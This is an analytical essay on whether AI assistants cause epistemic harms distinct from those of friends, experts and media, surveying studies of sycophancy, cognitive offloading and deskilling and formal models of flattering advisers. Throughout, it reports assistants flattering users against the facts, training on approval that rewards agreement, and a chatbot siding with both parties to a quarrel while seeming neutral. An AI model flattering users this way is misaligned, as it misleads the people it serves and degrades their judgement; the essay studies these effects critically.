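# Whether AI Assistants Cause Distinctive Epistemic Harms Compared with Human Advisers and Media

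## What counts as a distinctive epistemic harm

AI assistants are conversational systems, built on large language models, that answer questions, give advice and do tasks. Critics say they flatter users, weaken their reasoning and mislead them. People have made the same criticisms of friends, experts, search engines, newspapers and broadcasters, and researchers disagree about whether assistants cause a new kind of harm or the same kinds in a new way.

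Suppose a man lends his brother money, the brother is slow to repay it, and the man skips the brother's birthday dinner without explanation. He later describes the quarrel to a chatbot, a friend and a newspaper advice columnist. All three hear only his side, and all three tell him he was right to stay away. He becomes surer of himself and does not call his brother. If this harmed him, the chatbot contributed, but so did the friend and the columnist, and nothing so far makes the chatbot's contribution distinctive.

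### The terms

An epistemic harm is damage to a person's or group's ability to form true beliefs, reason well or know how much they know. The man in the quarrel suffers one if he comes away more certain than one side of a story can justify. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to whole societies. They think AI endangers a society's "collective capacity to form accurate beliefs". The debate over AI uses this wide sense of the phrase, but some philosophers use it more narrowly. Dunne and Kotsonis, for instance, discuss epistemic harms only in connection with epistemic injustice, as when prejudice leads a hearer to disbelieve an honest witness.

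Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a person more than the facts or merits warrant. Factual sycophancy concerns claims about the world, as when a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the assistant agrees. Social sycophancy concerns the person's actions and self-image. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user while contradicting their literal statement, so a test that looks only for agreement with claims would miss it. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark from an overlapping team, borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the value people draw from their self-image. It defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving a user's face, either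 by affirming it or by avoiding anything that might threaten it.

It is hard to decide what counts as excess. *FIGS* (2026), a rival method for scoring sycophancy over several turns of conversation, includes the objection that one of the ELEPHANT scorers flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the reply shifts towards the cue; and the shift makes the reply epistemically worse, for example by omitting a caveat or leaving a premise unexamined. In their example, a student complains that an academic adviser is overreacting and asks whether a paper's introduction is ready for a top conference. One reply credits the introduction with some strengths and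 suggests checking it against likely objections from reviewers. Another agrees that the adviser is too cautious and advises against spending much time on revision. Both replies are friendly, but only the second meets the third condition. In a 48-item trial of the rule, three annotators reached fair agreement on the final label (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

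The disagreement over how to define sycophancy affects comparisons between chatbots and people. A chatbot that opens every reply with sympathy will score as more sycophantic than a curt friend on any scale that counts sympathy as sycophancy, even if both reach the same verdict.

Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to a tool or another person to save effort. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* quotes the standard definition, which refers to "physical action" that lowers the demands of a task. That definition fits notebooks and calculators well, but Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, point out that people have offloaded onto each other for untold generations, by asking for reminders or dividing up what a group has to remember. In their memory game, a player trying to recall the positions of up to ten circles could click on a picture of a simulated helper, who then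 made all the remaining guesses. Comparing AI only with notebooks and calculators leaves out offloading onto other people, which is a closer precedent.

Offloading is not a harm in itself, but it may lead to reasoning degradation, in which people think, learn or persist less well after using help than they would have without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave one group of online participants eleven fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then took the assistant away. This group solved 71% of the next three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked without AI throughout. Deskilling is a more specific harm, in which a person loses an existing skill through lack of practice, as a sailor might after years of using satellite navigation.

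### Kind, degree and combination

Writers who call these harms distinctive may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

A harm is distinctive in kind if it requires a feature that human advisers and media lack entirely. Yang and colleagues come close to claiming this when they write that AI enables offloading "in a qualitatively different way from previous technologies", though human helpers could still be a precedent. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI hallucinations, argues more explicitly that hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation because they come from probabilistic systems with no understanding of accuracy and no intent to deceive.

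To support the claim that AI assistants cause a different kind of harm, a researcher has to name the feature that causes it, show that the harm disappears without that feature, and find no human or media source that produces the same harm by the same route. The philosopher Walter Maner faced the same problem with computers in general in the 1990s. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, he counted an ethical issue as unique to computing if it had no "satisfactory" analogy, meaning a case involving another kind of machine from which moral intuitions carry over readily. One of his examples was a hospital computer system in Washington that broke down in 1989 when its count of days outgrew the space reserved for it. A car's odometer also overflows and returns to zero, but the engine and brakes keep working, so Maner rejected the analogy.

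The hallucination commentary does less well by that standard when the test is applied to people as well as machines. Its opening example is a Google search summary that repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A hurried reporter could print the same story just as confidently. The reporter has some grasp of accuracy and, according to the commentary, the search system has none, but it is hard to see what difference that makes to a reader who believes the story.

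Human advisers can be sycophantic too. In *Do we advise as one likes?*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people advise a supposed partner on property prices, first without knowing the partner's opinion and then after seeing it. The advisers moved towards the partner's opinion even when they were rewarded for accuracy. Anyone who thinks AI sycophancy causes a harm with no human parallel therefore needs to identify something more specific than flattery.

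A harm is distinctive in degree if the mechanism is the same as in human advice or media but the effect is stronger or more frequent. Cheng and colleagues offer evidence for such a claim when they report that AI models affirm people's actions more often than other people do. Supporting the claim requires a measured gap between AI and a human baseline, which is what people do or say in the same situation. No gap, or a gap in the other direction, counts against it. Strength and frequency also need separate measurement. An assistant might flatter its user no more per conversation than a friend does but still do more damage because the user consults it every evening. An experiment that gives each participant only one conversation cannot detect this.

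Maner came to think that problems "merely aggravated" by computers deserved no special status. That rule may be sensible for deciding whether computer ethics should be its own academic field, but it is a poor way to judge how much harm people suffer, because most of the harm can come from making an existing problem worse.

A harm is distinctive in combination if it comes from features that each exist elsewhere but had not been combined in one source. An article on offloading in Time (2026) gave a typical version of this claim, describing AI as "endlessly patient, always available" and able to act as assistant, tutor, friend, lover and therapist. Encyclopedias are always available and some people are endlessly patient, so the claim has to rest on the combination. Johnson made a similar point about software around 2001 in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*. Property disputes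 were centuries old, but none had concerned anything with software's particular "cluster of characteristics", especially the ease of copying it.

Experiments can, in principle, test whether a combination of features causes a distinctive harm. A researcher varies two features separately and together, and checks whether the two together cause more harm than the sum of their separate effects. If one feature accounts for the whole effect, the combination does not explain the harm. Claims about combinations are easy to make without much thought, because almost any new product combines features that no earlier product did, and few people who make such claims name the pair of features they think causes the harm.

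### The comparison group

A study can speak to these claims only through the group it uses for comparison. Here is an example with invented numbers. A hundred people practise some problems alone and then average 70 on a test. Another hundred practise with an AI assistant and average 62. If chance decided who went into which group, and the gap is too large to be luck, the AI help did harm. Whether the harm is distinctive remains entirely open, since nobody in the study had help from anyone else. A third group, which practises with a human helper, changes that:

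| Average score after human help (invented) | AI help (62) against human help | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | No difference | Getting help costs 8 points, whoever gives it |
| 68 | AI 6 points lower | Human help costs 2 points and AI help costs 8, a difference in degree at least |
| 55 | AI 7 points higher | Human help does more damage than AI help |

Even a score of 68 might reflect the kind of help people received rather than its source, since the human helpers may have given hints while the assistant gave full answers. People can give full answers too, so a fair test of the source would have both kinds of helper give the same kind of help.

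Liu and colleagues contrast AI assistants with a good mentor, who knows when to withhold help. The contrast is plausible, and it is easy to overlook that their experiments included no mentors. They in effect compared AI help with an unaided control, a group that gets no help from any source. This comparison can show that AI help left people worse off, but not that a human helper would have done better.

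*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of people who were asked how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. One group first discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, one with another participant, and one with nobody. Participants found the chatbot more sycophantic than the human advisers, but the average donation did not differ significantly between the groups. This design is the right one for testing whether AI causes distinctive epistemic harms, though the result is only indirect evidence because a donation is a choice rather than a belief.

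The choice of human baseline also matters. Maier and colleagues object that the human data in Cheng and colleagues came overwhelmingly from Reddit, an online forum where people expect to argue. Cheng and colleagues checked part of their result against other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers, and found that it held. But neither Reddit users nor paid online workers are much like the friend in the quarrel, who has a friendship to protect and may have to see the man again soon.

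Some researchers use source-label experiments, in which everyone reads the same text, but some are told that an AI wrote it and others that a human did. This isolates the effect of believing that a machine wrote the advice, and leaves out any difference between what machines and people would write.

The verdict can change with the comparison even when the assistant stays the same. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment with 1,500 participants across 30 decision settings and found that AI advice, although sycophantic, narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. When they made the advice more sycophantic, the narrowing weakened. So the flattery did some damage relative to a less flattering assistant, while the advice as a whole still drew people together. (Closer together need not mean closer to the truth.)

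### What AI use displaces

The assistant should also be compared with whatever the person would have consulted otherwise, which might be a friend, a search engine or nobody. In the invented example, human help might lead to a score of 68, working alone to 70, and copying from a website of model answers to 58. A student who would have worked alone then loses 8 points by using the assistant, and a student who would have copied gains 4. The assistant's effect on a whole school depends on how many students of each sort it has, which an experiment that assigns people to groups cannot measure.

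There is little evidence on what people give up when they turn to AI. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of humans for serious conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to name the confidant they would normally turn to about a personal problem, then had them discuss the problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a separate three-week study by the same team, users of the sycophantic AI spent no less time with other people than users of the neutral one. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can spend as much time with others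 while confiding in them less.

Accurate advice can still do harm by displacing other information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of someone deciding whether to treat a case that may be in any of three states. Without AI, the decision maker finds it worth paying for more diagnostic information. The AI signal identifies the severe state perfectly, but whatever it shows, more information no longer seems worth its cost. The resulting decisions are worth about 17.6% less than they would have been without AI, although the decision maker still comes out ahead after counting the savings on diagnosis. This loss cannot occur in the model if there are only two possible states. The signal also need not come from a machine, since a trusted specialist who identified the severe cases and said no more would have the same effect.

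In the quarrel, too, the harm depends on what the man would have done without the chatbot. If he would have asked only the friend, who took his side anyway, the chatbot did him little harm. It did more if he would have waited overnight and rung his brother in the morning.

### What depends on the answer

Cheng and colleagues want regulators to treat sycophancy as a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm", and suggest auditing models' behaviour before release. If uncritical affirmation from anyone causes this harm, such audits would address only part of it, and there would be a case for wider measures, such as teaching people to give the other side's account when they ask for advice. Existing rules for human advisers might also be extended to AI. Johnson describes how lawyers and policymakers similarly tried to extend property law to software, but had difficulty because it was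 unclear what sort of thing a program was.

Even if a harm is not distinctive to AI, AI may be the best place to address it. A developer can change the advice that millions of people get by retraining one model, while no regulator has comparable control over the advice those people get from friends.

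## Arguments from the features of AI assistants, advisers and media

People who argue that AI assistants cause a new kind of harm usually start from the fact that assistants answer at any hour, on any subject, in private and at almost no cost. Those who argue that the harm is not new look for each of these features in an older source.

### The case for a new kind of source

Yang and colleagues expect AI to damage collective reasoning through three mechanisms. It can persuade and manipulate people, including through sycophancy, sometimes without anyone intending it. It lets people offload their thinking. And people and AI systems learn from each other's output, which can narrow the range of ideas both draw on. The mechanism they describe as qualitatively different is offloading. They also expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another. For instance, someone who has lost the habit of checking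 answers should be easier to mislead. They don't think AI is inherently harmful, and say it could also improve how people reason to an unprecedented degree.

Those who call AI offloading different in kind usually point to its scope. Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, observes that people used notebooks for memory, calculators for computation and maps for navigation, but can now hand over analysis, ideas and decisions as well. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, grant that worries about deskilling are not unique to AI, but argue that generative AI performs "epistemic labor" itself, such as explaining, weighing evidence and recommending a course of action. It also merges steps that used to be separate. Someone looking into a knee operation with a search engine can see which pages come from hospitals and which from clinics that sell the operation.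 An assistant may combine them into one paragraph, and the reader then loses an occasion to ask who is behind each claim.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, add two more differences between AI assistants and calculators. First, companies mostly sell AI through businesses that depend on engagement, whereas nobody designed calculators to keep people calculating for longer. Second, unlike a calculator, a personalised assistant adapts to its user, building a better model of the user with every exchange even as the user gets less practice. They concede that this second difference disappears with systems that keep no record of their users.

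These points distinguish AI assistants from calculators and writing, but they are much weaker at distinguishing them from people and media. A financial adviser takes over analysis and judgement, and may recommend a pension the client could never have evaluated. Commercial television companies have always wanted viewers to keep watching. Good salesmen learn about each customer.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, ask what happens when people hand over beliefs rather than tasks. They set three conditions for belief offloading: a person comes to believe something at least partly because of how an AI system framed or recommended it, the person acts on the belief, and the belief still guides what the person thinks and does after the conversation ends. They first require all three conditions, then allow that the first two may be enough. In their example,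 a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot which grocery store to use, and it recommends Waitrose, an upmarket chain. He keeps shopping there and comes to seem posh to other people and then to himself, although without the chatbot's advice he might have chosen the cheaper Aldi.

A neighbour could have sent the newcomer to Waitrose with the same result, and the definition covers that case too, since it includes offloading onto "tools, agents, or institutions". Guingrich and colleagues think AI still differs from human testimony because a witness passes on a belief that someone already holds, whereas an AI system generates or synthesises a claim that the user would not have reached independently. But a doctor who works out what a patient's symptoms mean also generates a claim that nobody held before the appointment. Their better argument is that most chatbot users rely on a few models, so a change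 to one model could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction, while the neighbour's advice reaches only one newcomer.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) locates the difference between humans and language models in how they produce answers. It lists seven things that human judgement has and language models lack: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. On this account, a model produces plausible language without evaluating it, and the user has the experience of knowing without having judged anything, a condition the paper calls "Epistemia".

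As with hallucinations, the difference matters only if it changes what reaches the user. It might do so by making hesitation a less reliable cue. People often take hesitation as a sign that a speaker doesn't know the subject well, but an assistant's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. This is a real weakness, though confidence tricksters and television pundits can also sound fluent when they are wrong.

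### The case for continuity

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates describes an Egyptian king who objects to writing because it will make people forgetful and let them seem wise without being so. Margondai and colleagues accept that people later raised similar alarms about the printing press, the calculator and the search engine, and that the feared collapse never came. The psychologist Amy Orben, in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), described how each new technology worries the public, researchers start again almost from nothing, and the next technology arrives before they have an answer. Sam Gilbert, who studies cognition at University College London, told Pillay that this is "such a well-worn argument" that anyone who makes it again needs a very good reason to think things are different now.

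The run of false alarms is a reason for scepticism, but some of the alarms were partly right. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their way unaided. That harm is narrow, and *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such harms to stay narrow. Skills such as arithmetic decay without practice, but basic abilities such as working memory hardly change even when people train them deliberately, so disuse may not change them much either. If that is right, people lose the particular skills they hand over to AI, as they did with calculators. But people can hand over drafting, planning and argument to an assistant, and losing practice at all of those is a much bigger loss than losing practice at long division.

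Socrates makes a second complaint in the *Phaedrus*, which writers on AI quote less often, that a text can only repeat the same words when questioned and cannot adapt to different readers. Assistants largely overcome both limitations, which has benefits and drawbacks. Someone stuck on an assistant's answer can ask for another one, whereas a reader stuck on a book has to think or find a teacher.

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig defended dependence on others more generally. He argued that no one has the time or ability to master every subject, so people have to rely on the word of others, and that a layperson can be more rational in deferring to an expert than in insisting on working everything out alone. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from this argument in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* and cautiously conclude that, since dependence is unavoidable, what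 matters is whether the source deserves trust. Hardwig's argument refutes the complaint that people who ask an assistant have stopped thinking for themselves, but it does not show that assistants are as reliable as the experts they replace, or that users can tell when they are less reliable.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argue that the notebook serves as his memory, and that the museum address he looks up in it was already among his beliefs. On this view, a person who offloads may simply have a larger mind. Guingrich and colleagues apply the idea to belief offloading, but the two cases match only loosely. Otto always has his notebook with him, trusts it automatically and, in the original case, had endorsed each entry when he wrote it down, whereas people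 cannot have already endorsed an assistant's answer to a question they have never considered. Clark now thinks AI "certainly isn't a notebook". The closest analogies he gave Pillay were a long-term couple, a think tank and a sports team, all of which are groups of people.

Institutions provide another precedent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work by Farrell and colleagues, who compare large models to libraries, which make human knowledge accessible, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise it on a huge scale. The comparison is useful because a market price or a credit rating, like a chatbot's answer, condenses information from many people into something none of them said. It is less useful for sycophancy, because bureaucracies rarely flatter the people they deal with.

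### The features one at a time

The table compares AI assistants with six older sources on nine features. "Courtier" here means anyone whose living depends on pleasing one powerful person.

| Feature | Friend | Paid expert | Courtier | Newspaper | Broadcaster | Social feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available at any hour | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Almost free per use | Uses up goodwill | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
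| Tailored to one person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | By selection |
| Private from people the user knows | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Covers almost any subject | Not in depth | No | Not in depth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rarely refuses a request | Sometimes | No | Yes | Takes none | Takes none | Takes none |
| No reputation at stake with the user | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Adjusts to approval | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
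| One source reaches millions | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of these features exists to some extent in older sources, so none is new in kind by itself. Human advisers are strongest on the personal features, and media on those related to scale. Social media feeds come closest to combining them all, but they cannot answer questions.

Media have long been available at any hour, but human advisers rarely are. Britain's Samaritans are an exception. They answer the phone free of charge day and night, though their volunteers try to avoid telling callers what to do.

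The limits on how often people ask for advice deserve more attention than they get. Money is one limit, but so is patience: most people sense when a friend is tired of hearing about the same quarrel, and they stop asking. An assistant doesn't run out of patience, so people can keep asking it. This doesn't make any single answer worse, but it lets people get many more answers.

Human advisers can also personalise what they say. A friend of twenty years usually knows far more about someone than an assistant does, and may remember their past quarrels. Marchal and colleagues worry that agents with long memories could shut users into an "epistemic silo" by showing them only what suits them. Critics of social feeds have the same worry. But feeds can only choose among existing posts, whereas an assistant can produce a new argument for whatever the user believes.

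Privacy is harder to judge. Priests, therapists and lawyers all hear secrets, and their professions have rules about what to do with them. Privacy prevents other people from correcting the advice. In the quarrel over the loan, nobody who knows the brother sees the chatbot's reply, whereas the friend might know the brother and hear his side later, and the columnist's readers can write in to object.

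The range of subjects on which an AI assistant can advise seems closer to being new. AIhub's *It's tempting to offload your thinking to AI* (2026) points out that people do not hand all their thinking to one person, and that they consider someone's trustworthiness and expertise before accepting help. A user who asks one assistant about tax, a rash and a marriage may consider these only once, or never. Small children depend on their parents for almost everything in much the same way, but adults mostly have not had a single adviser with such a range, at least not one that could go into detail about all of it.

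An ever-ready answer can make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could leave unanswered, chosen so that the AI advice would be wrong. Access to the AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, whether they asked for the advice or it simply appeared. People with access were correct about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalising mistakes only partly helped. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use, since the advice was wrong by design. The loss of "I don't know" is more worrying, but the comparison was with people who had no AI, and a human colleague who always offered an answer might have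 had the same effect.

Critics often object that assistants have no reputation to protect. A friend whose advice turns out badly loses some standing, and an expert may lose a client or a licence. AI companies have reputations too, but one bad answer about a family quarrel will seldom damage them. However, assistants should be less prone to flattery than friends, who flatter partly because they have a friendship to lose. Anonymous strangers on internet forums have no friendship to lose either, and they can be brutally frank. If assistants flatter more than these strangers do, the cause must be something else, most likely their training.

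### How training on approval can reward agreement

Developers commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have the model produce two replies to the same message, and a human rater picks the better one. They use many such choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives every reply a score. In the standard version, the probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring reply is 1 / (1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores, so the probability rises as the gap widens. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

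A slight preference for agreement among raters can produce an assistant that nearly always agrees, even if none of them asked for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies are equally accurate but one agrees with the user, that raters pick the agreeable one 60% of the time, and that the assistant gave each reply half the time before this stage. The gap in scores is then the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If the last step reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the assistant agrees 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. When β is 0.25, it agrees about 84% of the time, and when β is 0.1, about 98%.

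Raters can also discourage sycophancy, because they usually mark down an agreeable reply if they notice that it contains a false statement. This protection is weakest where raters cannot check the facts. A rater reading about the unpaid loan, like the assistant, has only one brother's account, so nothing in the conversation shows that a flattering reply is wrong. Approval training is therefore likely to encourage social sycophancy more than errors about easily checked facts, such as the capital of France.

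The timing of ratings adds to the problem, because a rating collected straight after a reply can reflect how pleasant or useful the reply seemed, but not which skills the user has lost a year later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which developers optimise AI to minimise "immediate cognitive friction" and users lose abilities over time as a result. It also notes that earlier tutoring software improved learning, so the pattern comes from what developers choose to reward and is not inevitable.

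Media companies sought their audiences' approval long before AI developers did. A newspaper that prints what its readers like to hear sells more copies, but it can learn little from sales figures about which paragraphs they liked. Social feeds are the closest precedent for AI assistants because they collect a signal for every post and every user. They adapt to individuals more than most assistants do, since a feed continually adjusts to each person's clicks, whereas AI developers usually pool ratings from many people to train one model. The raters may also be paid workers judging other people's conversations, who have less reason to enjoy flattery than the person being flattered.

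When developers train assistants on users' ratings, the assistants become more like social media feeds. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and later said that one probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The older signals had limited the flattery. Developers also train on written rules and on tasks with checkable answers, and can give these more weight. Training on approval therefore rewards pleasing the audience, as popular newspapers and royal courts do, but the feedback is more precise and developers have an unusually good chance of correcting the problem.

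### Two consultations a month or thirty

Frequency alone can make a chatbot do more harm than a friend. Suppose that each time the man in the quarrel tells his story to a sympathetic listener, whether the friend or the chatbot, his overconfidence grows by one point on a scale of 100 (an invented figure). If he sees the friend twice a month and talks to the chatbot every evening, the friend adds 2 points a month and the chatbot adds 30, fifteen times as much.

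If someone consults a chatbot fifteen times as often as a friend, the chatbot would do the same total harm only if each consultation did a fifteenth as much. If each did half as much, the chatbot would cause 15 points of harm a month, compared with the friend's 2.

The calculation assumes that the thirtieth conversation does as much harm as the first. If each repeat within the month instead has half the effect of the one before, two conversations add 1.5 points and thirty add almost 2, so the chatbot does only a third more harm than the friend. This is plausible when all the conversations concern the same quarrel, since a man who is already sure of himself can't become much surer. The fifteenfold figure is more plausible for thirty separate questions. Frequency also multiplies benefits, so thirty conversations with an assistant that gives good advice could leave him much better off than two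 with the friend.

According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT rose sixfold between July 2024 and July 2025, and people used it largely for information and advice. That total includes messages from new users, so it does not show that a typical person asks for advice six times as often. Finding out how harm accumulates will be harder than measuring use. Gilbert told Nautilus that a proper test would need a comparison group who had not used chatbots, which would be hard to find by now, and that denying people access for years to create one would be unethical.

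### An adviser's intimacy with a broadcaster's reach

Pillay also thinks it is unprecedented that AI gives users so much attention in return for only their data, though courtiers gave rulers similar attention and social media platforms also provide a service in return for data. Private, tailored advice from a source that serves millions is a more promising candidate for a distinctive feature of AI.

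Private conversations guided by a single shared source have partial precedents. When someone in England rings the health service's 111 line, the call handler works through questions from a computer system used across the country. Catholic priests have heard private confessions for centuries while teaching one doctrine. But the phone line deals only with health, and priests differ in temperament and judgement. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) points to a different combination, in which AI produces, mediates and receives information. A newspaper's staff also do all three, but not in a separate private conversation with each reader. AI assistants combine features that had not previously been combined on this scale.

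Whether the combination causes any additional harm depends on the kind of error. To start with simple mistakes, suppose a million people each ask a different friend to estimate some risk, and the friends are typically wrong by 10 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, they nearly cancel out, and the average belief is off by about a hundredth of a point. If everyone instead asks the same assistant, and a quarter of the variance in its errors is common to all its answers, the typical error for each person is still 10 points, but the average belief is off by about 5. Real friends share prejudices, so their errors would cancel less completely, and a broadcaster could cause the same collective error as an assistant. But a broadcaster's rivals can hear the mistake and contradict it, whereas each user of an assistant sees only their own conversation.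 On the other hand, researchers can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times and look for a pattern in its answers, which nobody can do with a million friends.

Flattery can push people toward opposite conclusions. If two brothers describe the same unpaid loan to the same assistant, it may tell each of them that he is right. A broadcaster could hardly do that. Two friends, each loyal to one brother, could have the same effect, except that people usually allow for a friend's loyalty. Guingrich and colleagues report that people tend to see language models as unbiased experts, and a brother who thinks he has consulted a neutral party has less reason to discount the verdict. An assistant that sides with each brother while seeming neutral could therefore do damage that neither a friend nor a broadcaster would do alone. If the brothers have stopped speaking, they are also unlikely to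 discover that it sided with both of them.

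## Formal models of advisers and media that flatter

How much a listener should discount a favourable opinion depends on why the source might give it. Economists modelled this long before chatbots existed, using employees and newspapers as examples. Their models can't be used to measure how much harm people suffer in practice, but the assumptions that lead to harm in them are explicit, so a reader can check whether any is true only of AI.

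### Yes-men and newspapers

The classic model of flattery at work is Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss also has a rougher estimate of her own. If neither of them will ever learn the true figure, she can judge his work only by how close his answer comes to hers. So if he has some idea of her estimate, he will move his answer towards it.

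The boss in this model wants the truth and doesn't enjoy agreement for its own sake. The trouble arises because she has to judge a worker's answer by comparing it with her own opinion. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue instead that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

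People who rate an assistant's answers are in the same position as the boss in Prendergast's model whenever they can't check the facts. But the part of the model about effort fits employees better than software, which has no desire to avoid work, so the model's assumptions are, if anything, less true of AI than of people.

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) found a similar incentive in news. Readers in their model are Bayesian, meaning they revise their beliefs according to the laws of probability, and they don't know how accurate a newspaper is. As an invented example, suppose a reader is 90% sure a bridge is safe. She would expect a newspaper that is always right to call the bridge unsafe 10% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time to do so 26% of the time, mostly by mistake. If she thought the two kinds were equally common, a report that the bridge is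 unsafe should make her 72% sure she is reading the less accurate one. A newspaper that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to hold back true but surprising reports. In the model, this can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers. Newspapers slant their reports less when readers get independent evidence of the truth.

Real newspapers follow their readers to some extent. *What Drives Media Slant?* (2006), a study of American dailies by the same two economists, found that readers' preferences explained about 20% of the variation in political slant, and the owner's identity far less.

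In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI companies and at first get the opposite result. In their model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is and wants it to look just as reliable on the user's topic, where it may be worse. The assistant gives an estimate rather than choosing between safe and unsafe. Suppose the user expects a figure of 100 and the evidence points to 110. A very reliable assistant should answer about 109.7, while a weak one should stay closer to the user's expectation and answer 103. An answer further from what the user expects is therefore a sign of reliability, so a company with a weak assistant will have it exaggerate to look strong. If users never check, the best answer for the company is about 105.4.

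In Cheng and Reshidi's model, an assistant flatters users when they check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Checking tends to expose an assistant that is weaker than advertised, so the company gains by keeping answers close to what the user already thinks. In one example, users rarely check answers they expected and check about a quarter of the most surprising ones. The assistant then shifts about 85% of its assessments towards the user's opinion, even though the company isn't rewarded for agreement itself. The flattery disappears on topics where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised.

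One assumption here is that the company decides in advance how its assistant will turn evidence into answers and can't reconsider for each question. This sounds specific to AI, since training a model does it literally, but a newspaper with a fixed editorial line or a consultancy with a house style comes close. People check human advisers, too, mainly when they hear something unwelcome.

### What an agreeable answer is worth

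These models explain why a source might flatter, but the harm also depends on how the listener interprets the answer. Suppose a user who is 60% sure of a claim asks a source whose private information is right 80% of the time, and the source agrees with her.

If the source is honest, it agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. The probability that she is right and hears agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that she is wrong and hears agreement is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. When she hears agreement, her belief should therefore rise from 60% to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%.

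Suppose the source flatters half the time, agreeing regardless of its information, and is honest otherwise. It agrees with her in 90% of the cases where she is right and 60% of the cases where she is wrong. The same calculation gives 0.54 / 0.78, so her belief should rise only to about 69%. If she doesn't know about the flattery, her belief still rises to 86%.

A user who knows exactly how often the source flatters avoids this overconfidence, but she still gets half as many useful warnings as she would from an honest source, and scepticism cannot recover the rest. An honest source would contradict her 44% of the time, and the flatterer does so 22% of the time. A contradiction from either source should lower her belief to the same level, about 27%, because a flatterer's disagreement is always sincere.

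The calculation uses the user's starting belief, the source's accuracy and how often the source flatters the user. None of these is specific to AI, so the calculation also applies to a relative or a newspaper.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

A source can mislead by choosing which examples to show, even if it expresses no opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and asks for more evidence. If the chatbot were unbiased, it would draw examples from the world as it is, and she would approach the truth over time. A sycophantic chatbot draws them from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were correct. She doesn't know this, so she treats each example as independent support.

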